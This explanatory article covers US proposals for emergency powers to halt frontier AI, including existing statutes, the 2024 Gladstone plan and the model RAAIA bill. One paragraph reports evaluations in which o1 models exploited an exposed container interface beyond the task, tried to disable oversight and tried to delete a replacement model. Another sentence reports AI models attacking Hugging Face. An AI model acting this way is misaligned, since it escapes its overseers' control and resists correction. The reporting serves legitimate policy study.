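# Emergency powers over frontier AI: proposals to let the US government halt development in a crisis

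## What an emergency power over AI is, and what US law already allowed

An emergency power over AI is a government's legal authority to stop or restrict work on an AI system because of an urgent danger. US proposals for this power concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a few well-funded companies build. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) used the term for models with capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Two 2024 documents set out the power in detail: an action plan that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, and a model bill by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Congress had written the existing law in this area for wars, sanctions and trade.

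### Training runs, chips and weights

A developer makes a frontier model in a training run. Thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of text and other data, often for months, and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which special legal rules apply.

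All this needs equipment that a government can find. Few companies supply the chips, and the data centers that house them are large, costly and hard to hide. The US government already limits access to these chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The chip designer Nvidia modified its products to comply, and a year later the department barred exports of the modified versions too. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) recount the episode in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. A halt during training is also reversible. Developers save copies of the model during a run and can resume from the last one, so they would lose time and money but not the work already saved.

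A training run produces a set of model weights, "the billions of numbers that make up a model" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model over the internet, the developer can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after an export-control order. Once weights are published or stolen, people can copy them to machines that no official knows about, and an order to the developer will not bring those copies back. Proposals for emergency powers therefore cover training and storage as well as release.

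### Permits, emergency orders and moratoriums

Governments have three tools for controlling AI development, and debates often fail to distinguish them. A permit, or licence, is permission that a developer must obtain from a regulator before training, holding or releasing a model, whether or not anyone has seen a danger. An emergency order stops a particular developer or restricts a particular model for a limited time, after an official finds an urgent danger. Until then, development can go ahead. A general moratorium halts a whole class of activity, such as every training run above a compute threshold, however careful the individual developer has been.

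Emergency powers, moratoriums and licensing can overlap in practice. An emergency order addressed to every frontier developer amounts to a moratorium. A government can also create something like a permit system without a licensing statute. In *The Many Open Questions*, for example, Conner (2026) applies the phrase "de facto" licensing to a federal framework that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October 2026.

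Five features determine how much power a law of this kind confers:

- Trigger: the condition that must hold before anyone can use the power, such as a declared emergency or a finding of danger.
- Holder: the person or agency that decides.
- Scope: what an order can reach, from one model to an entire industry, and from chips to weights.
- Duration: how long an order lasts and what it takes to renew it.
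- Review: who can overturn the order, how quickly, and whether it stays in force in the meantime.

The features have to be read together, because a loose trigger matters a great deal if the order can run for years, but less if the order lapses after a few days and a judge can hear the developer at once.

### Whether to create the power in advance

Supporters of an emergency power worry mainly that someone could use a model to make biological or chemical weapons or carry out major cyberattacks (weaponization), or that an AI system could act against its developers' intentions and they could not stop it (loss of control). They argue that either danger could develop faster than Congress can pass a law and do irreversible damage, so a government that waited for a crisis before seeking authority would get it too late.

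Some evidence supports the part of this argument about speed. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, observe that developers increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which in British government tests could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to the Associated Press report by Boak (2026), *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. This is one executive's forecast, but even 12 months is short compared with the time Congress usually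 needs to pass a major statute. Bullock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that substantial federal AI legislation could be years away.

President Trump rejected the call for new controls, replying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that existing law, including the Defense Production Act, already gave the government enough power, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

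The general objection to emergency powers is that presidents stretch and renew them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran is still in effect, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its latest renewal in November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the number of ongoing emergencies under the main economic powers statute has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s. Use of the Defense Production Act has also widened. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In the month it was published, the administration turned to the act to bring down fuel prices, according to CBS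 News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

The government can also pressure a company by threatening to invoke a power. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

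This record is a strong reason to distrust broad triggers and easy renewal, but a weaker reason to have no AI statute at all, because most of the stretching involved old laws with vague terms that a president could still use to act on AI. Some supporters of a new power accept that it could be abused. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models, also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

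### What the statutes offered in 2024

The July 2024 memorandum by Bullock and colleagues is the most complete survey of the law as it stood when the two proposals appeared. It covers laws that might let the government track and license AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their spread. Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing law could not support a full system of that kind. They found several partial tools, and rated the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising.

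#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry toward military needs. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act therefore gives a president no general power to seize a data center.

Three titles of the act remain in force. Title III lets the government support production through subsidies, loans and purchases. Title VII lets it collect information from companies. President Biden relied on Title VII in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. These reports could alert officials to a dangerous run but could not stop it. Title VII also protects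 companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggested that developers could use this protection to agree on a pause, though it would bind only those willing to join.

Under Title I, the president can compel companies to put government contracts ahead of all others, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks the national defense requires. The memorandum describes two ways to use these powers against a training run. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that failed them to put other work ahead of frontier models. Either might stall a domestic run. Bullock and colleagues considered such a use unlikely and more aggressive than any before it. They wrote that no administration had used the allocation power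 since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts pandemic-era orders that redirected medical supplies as uses of that power, but he too regards the broader Title I powers as largely untested.

The act's purpose is a further obstacle. Critics of Biden's order said that the DPA exists to promote production and cannot support restrictions. Bullock and colleagues were not convinced by this objection to safety reporting, since testing is a normal part of making a sophisticated product. Their answer would be harder to apply to an order meant to prevent a product from being made. Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A president trying to halt a dangerous training run would have to justify the order under a test about shortages.

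The DPA's position has since weakened. Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, and the act lapsed that October and November. Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). By mid-September the expiry date had moved to December, according to Phillips. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. It passed committee 41 to 0 in April 2026.

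#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad (Congressional Research Service, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)*, 2025). The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or foreign national.

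The government could use IEEPA to make American AI developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad. Biden's order used the act to start work on a rule that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. But the act exempts "informational materials", and Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear whether model weights are covered. IEEPA also offers no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model in an American data center, unless the government can identify a foreign transaction to prohibit.

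The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, holding 6 to 3 that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The ruling suggests that judges will be reluctant to read a sweeping new power into general emergency language. The case also shows that review can be slow. Trump announced the tariffs in April 2025, and they remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled because the lower courts that ruled against them paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An AI developer under a comparable order could lose most of a year before winning its case.

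#### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations require a licence for sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without the usual public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering certain chips bound for China and Russia.

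These rules could stop weights from leaving the country and bar foreign employees from working with them, which would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers. They would not directly stop a domestic training run staffed by people entitled to do the work. They also generally exempt published software, so they offer little control over a model whose weights are already public. An order against publication might face a First Amendment challenge, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption code. Bullock and colleagues thought the government's case might be stronger for weights, because weights instruct a computer and communicate nothing a person can read.

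In 2024, US export controls on AI applied mostly to chips. A later Biden rule extended them to some model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it. According to Rozenshtein, the June 2026 order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The three laws differ on each of the five features:

| | DPA, Title I | IEEPA | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National defense need and a finding of scarcity | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Commerce's judgment of a risk to security or foreign policy |
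| Holder | President; Commerce for most industrial goods | President | Commerce Department |
| Scope | Contracts, materials, services, facilities | Transactions with a foreign element | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals |
| Duration | No fixed limit on an order, but the act itself expires | One year, renewable without limit | No fixed limit |
| Review | Courts | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to veto | Courts, but Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review |

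#### Shutting down data centers, and acting without a statute

An older law comes closer to giving the president the power to shut AI down. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in war or a national emergency, close or take over devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Bullock and colleagues observe that, read literally, this covers many modern computers and perhaps whole data centers, though some facilities might be exempt because they send their data through optical fiber. They found no case in which a president had used the section and doubted that courts would accept it as a basis for regulating AI. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier considered a milder measure, compulsory government testing of models before release. They thought that neither the 1934 law nor IEEPA could support it, and that the DPA was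 an unlikely basis for it.

A president cannot simply fill such gaps by decree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have treated as the standard guide, that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when he acts against its will.

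## The Gladstone action plan of March 2024

In *Defense in Depth*, the Gladstone action plan, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) recommended that Congress pass legislation establishing a new regulator, a licensing system for frontier AI and emergency powers over developers. Until Congress acted, they wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards under existing law.

### Origins and method

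Gladstone AI was a four-person company that briefed government officials on AI. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers began briefing the government in 2021. Many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for handling them. Late that year, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, accepted the job.

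In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Public records date the award to November, but Gladstone's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, dates the commission to October.

The work took thirteen months. Harris, Harris and Beall consulted more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts and staff at the frontier AI companies. They delivered the report on February 26, 2024, and it became public on March 11, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. A disclaimer on the first page states that the report's views are not those of the State Department or the US government. The State Department did not answer TIME's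 questions about the report.

Official attitudes also affected the wording. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that he and his colleagues had met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction" and even "AGI". The plan defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains.

### From interim safeguards to a permanent regulator

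For the first one to three years, the plan relied on the executive branch, because Harris and colleagues feared that events would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They proposed an AI Observatory to keep the government informed about frontier development, interim safety and security rules for developers, and an interagency task force to oversee those rules. Controls on the supply of AI chips would preserve the government's options. Harris and colleagues named four laws that might provide the authority, including the Defense Production Act, but acknowledged that these might not apply. The survey by Bullock and colleagues supported that doubt a few months later.

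Alongside these rules, the government would prepare for emergencies. Agencies would develop a framework of "indications and warnings", an intelligence term for pre-agreed signs of an approaching threat. They would also train officials and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. The rules on computing power should then give officials at least as many months as they would need, according to these plans, to respond to a dangerous system.

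Congress would put the permanent system in place from about the fourth year. A Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) would write rules and license the development and deployment of advanced models. Developers would have a legal duty of care, including preventing accidental harm and keeping their model weights secure. The most serious violations would be crimes. TIME reported that the plan also urged the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Internationally, the plan called for a treaty and a new agency to verify compliance.

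### The emergency powers

The same legislation would define emergency powers. Section 4.2.3 of the full plan sets them out, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, summarized that section in a long review soon after publication. Edouard Harris called the review a good and accurate summary overall, though he corrected its reading of the plan's numerical thresholds. From the executive summary and Mowshowitz's account, the powers look like this:

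- Trigger: a dangerous and fast-moving AI incident that could do irreversible harm to national security.
- Holder: for Congress to define. FAISA would be the natural choice for suspending licences, since it would issue them.
- Scope: suspending a developer's licence, ordering it to halt certain activities or take precautions, and, at the extreme, a general moratorium.
- Duration: no limit in the executive summary.
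- Review: developers could sue for their economic losses if the action later proved unjustified.

The trigger fits an AI emergency better than the shortage test in the Defense Production Act, and requiring irreversible harm would rule out many ordinary accidents. But an incident that "could" cause such harm may be very unlikely to do so, and the summary sets no standard of proof. With a trigger this loose, and a power to stop the whole industry with no fixed end date, lawsuits would be the main check.

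The right to compensation is the most distinctive part of the design. It would let officials act before anyone could prove the danger, and taxpayers would pay for a mistake instead of the developer. It would also give officials a reason to prefer narrow orders, since a moratorium could bring claims from every company it stopped. Congress would have to include this right in the statute, because the federal government generally cannot be sued without its consent.

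Compensation paid afterward would not end a mistaken order, and a small company might fail before a court ruled. Judges would also need a test for "unjustified". If they judged by what happened later, a successful order might look unnecessary because the disaster it prevented never happened. If they asked only whether officials had acted reasonably on the evidence they had, few developers would win. A short time limit and a fast hearing would deal with these problems more directly, and compensation could supplement both.

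Mowshowitz wrote that emergency powers should always make people nervous, and he disliked how the plan framed them. But he still wanted the government to be able to make a company stand down while officials worked out whether its AI was getting out of control.

### The breakout timeline and the compute tiers

To compare a rule's safety benefits with its drawbacks, Harris and colleagues used what they called an AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Arms-control experts use "breakout" in a similar way for the time a country would need to make enough material for one nuclear bomb. In the plan's example, the target was 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system, under worst-case assumptions.

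A simplified calculation, which is not the plan's own, shows how such a target limits computing power. Outside forecasters estimated that GPT-4's training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so an actor who needed exactly that long would be computing at this average rate:

2.1 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 4.7 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in early 2024, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. If training used 40% of that capacity, the actor would need about 1,100 chips to finish in 18 months. Doubling the number of chips, or halving the number of operations through better algorithms, would shorten the run to nine months. A regulator who wanted to preserve the 18 months would therefore have to tighten the limits as algorithms improved.

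The plan recognized this difficulty, warning in a passage quoted by TIME that controlling AI through computing power could eventually become impractical. It discussed blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm the US industry and be unfeasible.

The example regime sorted models into four tiers, with Tier 2 beginning at 10^23 FLOP, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. Developers of Tier 2 models would have to run the MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and a score of 70% would move a model up to Tier 3. The plan treated a leak of Tier 3 weights as an irreversible event that could create a significant risk to national security. It classed Tier 4 models as too dangerous to develop for now, because developers might lose control of them.

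By the outside estimate, GPT-4 used about twice the compute of the Tier 4 threshold. The example would therefore have put a model already on sale into the forbidden category, probably along with Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME instead described the example as a ban that might start just above the level of GPT-4 and Gemini, which would have left current models legal and stopped only their successors. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so the estimate could be wrong, but it would have to be more than about twice the true figure for GPT-4 to fall below the threshold.

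On either description, the top tier amounts to a general moratorium on the most advanced training, which FAISA could enforce without an emergency. The agency could raise the limit once developers had shown that advanced models were safe, or lower it after finding dangerous capabilities in existing ones. The emergency powers would have let it stop the training of models below the limit too.

### The dispute over the thresholds

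Mowshowitz supported the structure of licences and tiers but thought the numbers far too low. He argued that 10^25 FLOP was an unreasonable place to forbid development without much stronger evidence, since it would mean either withdrawing existing models or giving their owners a permanent monopoly. He also expected such low limits to drive development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries, and to make an international agreement harder to reach. His own suggestions were 10 to 1,000 times higher:

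| Tier | Start in the plan's example (FLOP) | Start suggested by Mowshowitz (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2: testing required | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 3: a leak could threaten national security | 10^24 | At least 10^25, more realistically 10^26 |
| 4: too dangerous to develop | 10^25 | At least 10^27, more likely 10^28 |

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the AI developer Stability AI, also criticized the thresholds. Edouard Harris replied to both men that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said they only showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles. Any fixed number might soon be out of date, which was another reason the plan would give the regulator broad freedom to set the rules.

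Mowshowitz accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He thought the warning should appear wherever a reader might see the numbers, and that the examples should be figures Gladstone would really choose. Harris's reply shows that the plan did not demand a ban on GPT-4, but it does not settle whether a regulator should have the discretion to impose one. An agency that used the breakout method with the same assumptions could arrive at the same limit.

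One argument for starting with a low threshold is that algorithms keep improving, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year, and agencies may find it politically hard to lower a limit that companies have planned around. Still, the example threshold appears too strict in hindsight, because GPT-4 went into wide use without causing the kind of loss of control that Tier 4 was meant to prevent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved much later models than GPT-4.

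A related dispute concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was generally a wonderful thing and that he and his colleagues had looked hard for ways to avoid restricting it. But they concluded that users could remove a model's safeguards too cheaply and that nobody could reverse a release. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe. Brooks (2025), in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*, warned that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

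### The evidence from inside the companies

Gladstone cited unnamed employees of frontier AI companies. One described a lab that tested a newly improved autonomous system without any monitoring or controls. Another reported a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Several estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with "global and irreversible" effects during 2024, with answers ranging from 4% to 20%.

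Mowshowitz found most of this believable but doubted that it would persuade a skeptic. To support its claim that companies lacked safeguards against loss of control, the plan quoted three of the roughly 200 people Gladstone had consulted. A skeptic could assume these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the employees thought their company was unprepared. He also pointed out that the question about 2024 was vague, since even an election result might have global and irreversible effects. No AI catastrophe took place that year, but that is weak evidence against a risk of 4%.

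Gladstone published more evidence a year later in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies how likely people were to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. Typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. Respondents with a financial stake in the companies gave much the same answers as those without one, which counts against the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to win favorable regulation. But 12 people are too few to represent the field, and Harris and Harris do not explain how they chose them.

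The published tests they cited are stronger evidence, because other researchers can examine them. In one cybersecurity exercise, OpenAI's o1-preview had to retrieve text from a software container that failed to start. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface and used it to launch a new container that printed the text. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested the related o1 model. It tried to disable its oversight in 2% of cases when the scenario implied it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to delete the successor model in 13% of cases. The settings were artificial, but the tests gave the plan's concern about control some support beyond the opinions of worried employees.

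The claim about theft is harder to check. Company insiders told Gladstone that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that no one had publicly reported stolen weights turning up anywhere. The Harrises later cited a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group that targeted OpenAI employees. Both cases are evidence of espionage against AI companies, but neither confirms that frontier weights were stolen.

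### Prospects of adoption

Allen told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt a ban on training above a threshold. Federal policy at the time used compute thresholds to require more transparency, and he did not expect that to change without an outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, experts would have been just as doubtful about reporting thresholds. As Allen predicted, Congress has so far not banned training above any threshold.

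The plan's timetable was another obstacle. Harris and colleagues argued that AI could advance faster than ordinary policymaking, but they left the emergency powers to legislation planned for year four and beyond. In a crisis before then, the president would have had to rely on the same untested statutes that had made new powers seem necessary. A month later, the Center for AI Policy published a model bill with draft text for much of the plan's legislative part.

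Mowshowitz also thought the plan left out the best arguments against regulation. It answered claims that companies could regulate themselves, that rules would weaken American competitiveness, and that catastrophic risk was a distraction or did not exist. It did not address the government's record of regulating badly or the danger that large companies would shape the rules in their favor. Both objections apply to emergency orders as well as licenses. An official with close ties to one developer could use an order to hold back its rivals, and compensation would reach them only after the favored company had gained its lead.

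### What Beall and the Harrises have argued since

Beall left Gladstone to start a political action committee, Americans for AI Safety, which launched the day the report came out. It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) told an audience that there might be only three years left to act. He called for export controls, military adoption of AI, more openness between government and industry, and diplomacy with China, and he was willing to consider nationalization if necessary. According to the newsletter Nimitz Tech, he testified to a House committee that June about two races, one with China for economic and military dominance and another against time to control superintelligence.

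The Harris brothers also moved toward a larger role for the state. They recalled that before the 2024 plan came out, a researcher at one lab had taken Jeremie aside and urged him to recommend nationalizing frontier research, which they had considered too extreme. By April 2025 they were examining how the government could back a national superintelligence project, probably under the Department of Energy and in partnership with private companies. Edouard wrote that year that whole government offices now took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 he would have been lucky to find one person among the skeptics who did.

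Harris and Harris kept the idea of a halt but applied it within the project. They wrote that the government must be able to stop development in three situations: a serious security breach, technical evidence that superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or a serious risk that oversight of the project would fail. These triggers are more specific than the one in 2024. Several leaders, separately representing strategy, security and control, would have to approve major decisions to go ahead with dangerous training runs. The brothers compared this arrangement to the chain of command for nuclear weapons, but did not specify how many people should sign or which decisions should count as major.

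A government that ran the project would not need to take a developer to court to stop it. But it would be judging its own work while racing China, and the Harrises warned that leaders in that position would be tempted to dismiss ambiguous signs of danger or settle for superficial fixes. They proposed giving technical staff direct access to the oversight team, protecting whistleblowers and appointing a full-time official for AI control with some authority over the whole project. They also argued that the United States could risk stopping only if it had a secure lead, and proposed actively delaying China's progress to get one. The 2024 plan had proposed a treaty and an international agency to restrain other countries. By 2025 the brothers ruled out any agreement that depended on trusting China, and thought the technology to verify an agreement was still years away.

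## The Center for AI Policy's model act of April 2024

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) put an emergency power over AI into statutory language. The Center for AI Policy wrote it as model legislation, a complete bill that members of Congress could introduce whole or borrow from. The Center's web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) matched the act to the Gladstone plan's proposals for legislation, though the Center did not agree with everything in the plan. The page is dated March 11, the day the plan became public. The Center formally announced the act on April 9. In the announcement, *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe said that the government must be ready to intervene rapidly in an AI emergency.

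Four volunteers with no political experience had launched the Center in June 2023, according to Green-Lowe's 2025 appeal for donations. Its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, already listed the ability to shut down projects as an aim of the regulation it wanted.

### The permit system behind the emergency power

Like the Gladstone plan, the act would have created FAISA as the new regulator. The president would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section review of the bill, describes four tiers of AI systems:

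- Low concern: at first, any system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. No restrictions applied.
- Medium concern: systems at or above 10^24 FLOP that did not belong in a higher tier. Developers had to register their training plans, test the model every month and stop training if it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks.
- High concern: systems with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or near the frontier. Developers needed permits.
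- Extremely high concern: a category for FAISA to define within a year.

The second tier began at ten times the figure in Gladstone's example, but that was only about a twentieth of the estimated compute used for GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought this threshold was too low, although it matched the number he had suggested for Gladstone's second tier.

A high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. A randomly chosen panel of three FAISA judges would decide each application within 60 days. A developer could appeal to a board inside the agency and then to the courts.

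These permits would make an emergency order much easier to carry out, because FAISA would know where the chips and weights were and who was responsible for them. Green-Lowe argued that a government without such records would need at least several months to hire experts and identify data centers before it could tell particular companies to stop. He wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, though he did not advocate one.

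### What the emergency provisions allowed

The trigger for the emergency powers was a national security risk related to AI. Officials would not have to wait for an incident, which the Gladstone plan's wording would require. The catch-all power at the end of the list required an "imminent major security risk", but Mowshowitz does not report that condition for the other powers. The bill listed bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI agents as examples of threats that could create major security risks.

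Two people would hold the power. The Administrator could act first, and the president could then declare an emergency. Once that happened, the available measures reached well beyond the developer that had caused the alarm:

- Against a developer, officials could suspend permits, order frontier work to stop or demand safety precautions.
- They could seize model weights and restrict access to hardware.
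- They could impose a general moratorium on the whole industry.
- The Administrator could also take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that he considered necessary against an imminent risk.

The listed powers already include the most drastic one, a moratorium, which makes the catch-all clause less alarming. The clause would still let the Administrator invent measures that Congress had never considered, and the words "deems necessary" would make his judgment hard to challenge.

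Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called the powers to enforce these orders "dictatorial" in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024), an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. After a presidential declaration, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software. Guards could remove people from a site and take control of it, and the Administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals.

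Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The same range would apply to training a model after FAISA had refused a permit, or to knowingly breaking a permit's conditions. Mowshowitz considered these penalties severe but probably acceptable, since prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant had defied the order or knowingly broken the rules. He was more troubled that the penalties were inconsistent, since a developer who never applied for a permit would commit only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year.

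The penalty would leave a developer little choice but to obey even a mistaken order and sue later. FAISA employees would also be under pressure, because the bill, Chilson found, made it a crime for them to refuse their duties "willfully and intentionally". A fast court hearing would therefore be an important safeguard, but neither Chilson nor Mowshowitz describes one for emergency orders. A developer would probably have to rely on ordinary litigation, which took most of a year in the tariff case.

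### How long a halt could last

Three 2024 accounts of the time limits on the act's emergency powers differ. Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Mowshowitz reported that the president could declare an emergency for up to a year and would need Congress to go beyond that.

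The last two accounts fit together, because they concern different stages of the same emergency. A halt would continue only if these people acted in turn:

1. The Administrator identifies the danger and issues the first order. Without the president's approval, it ends after two months.
2. The president declares an emergency, which can keep the restrictions in force for up to a year.
3. Congress approves an extension. If it does nothing, the emergency ends.

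Chilson's six months may have been a simple mistake, or it may have been the longest the Administrator's order could last with the president's approval, in which case he was wrong only about the Administrator being able to reach it alone. Two months is the better-supported figure for how long the order could last without that approval. Green-Lowe had an interest in making the bill look moderate, but he was responsible for writing and editing it, and his correction is specific. None of the three men quoted the clause, however, so its exact wording could still change this reading.

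The third step is the act's best protection against a permanent emergency. The RAAIA would put the burden on those who want to continue an emergency, while the National Emergencies Act puts it on those in Congress who want to stop a renewal. A president might try to escape the limit by declaring a new emergency when the first one ends, and none of the three accounts mentions a rule against that.

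Two months is still a long time to let one appointed official close an industry. A president can approve an order in a day, so a limit of one or two weeks would have served the same purpose at less risk.

### Prior restraint

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the proposal an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterward. US courts almost always reject such orders. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would damage national security.

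Mowshowitz quoted Duffield's remark and replied that such critics object to every bill in the same terms, so their warnings are useless for telling a bad bill from an unconstitutional one. His complaint may be fair, but it does not answer the legal argument.

The strength of the First Amendment argument depends on what the government is trying to stop. Owning chips is not speech, and a training run in progress has not yet produced anything to publish. An order against releasing weights is more vulnerable, though perhaps less so than the old export rules on encryption code. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of restrictions on AI models and research, treats the First Amendment as a serious litigation risk but concludes that lawmakers can regulate effectively if they draft carefully.

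The RAAIA's permits were not drafted carefully enough to meet the standards courts apply to licenses for speech, which include clear criteria and a prompt judicial decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law partly because a censor could hold up a film without a quick ruling by a judge. Under the RAAIA, FAISA would score applicants on factors that included their reputation, and Mowshowitz himself worried that an administration could use this discretion to deny a permit to someone like Elon Musk. If courts treated the release of weights as speech, they might well strike down the deployment permit, but the power to halt a dangerous training run could survive.

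### Whether the act escaped Congress and the courts

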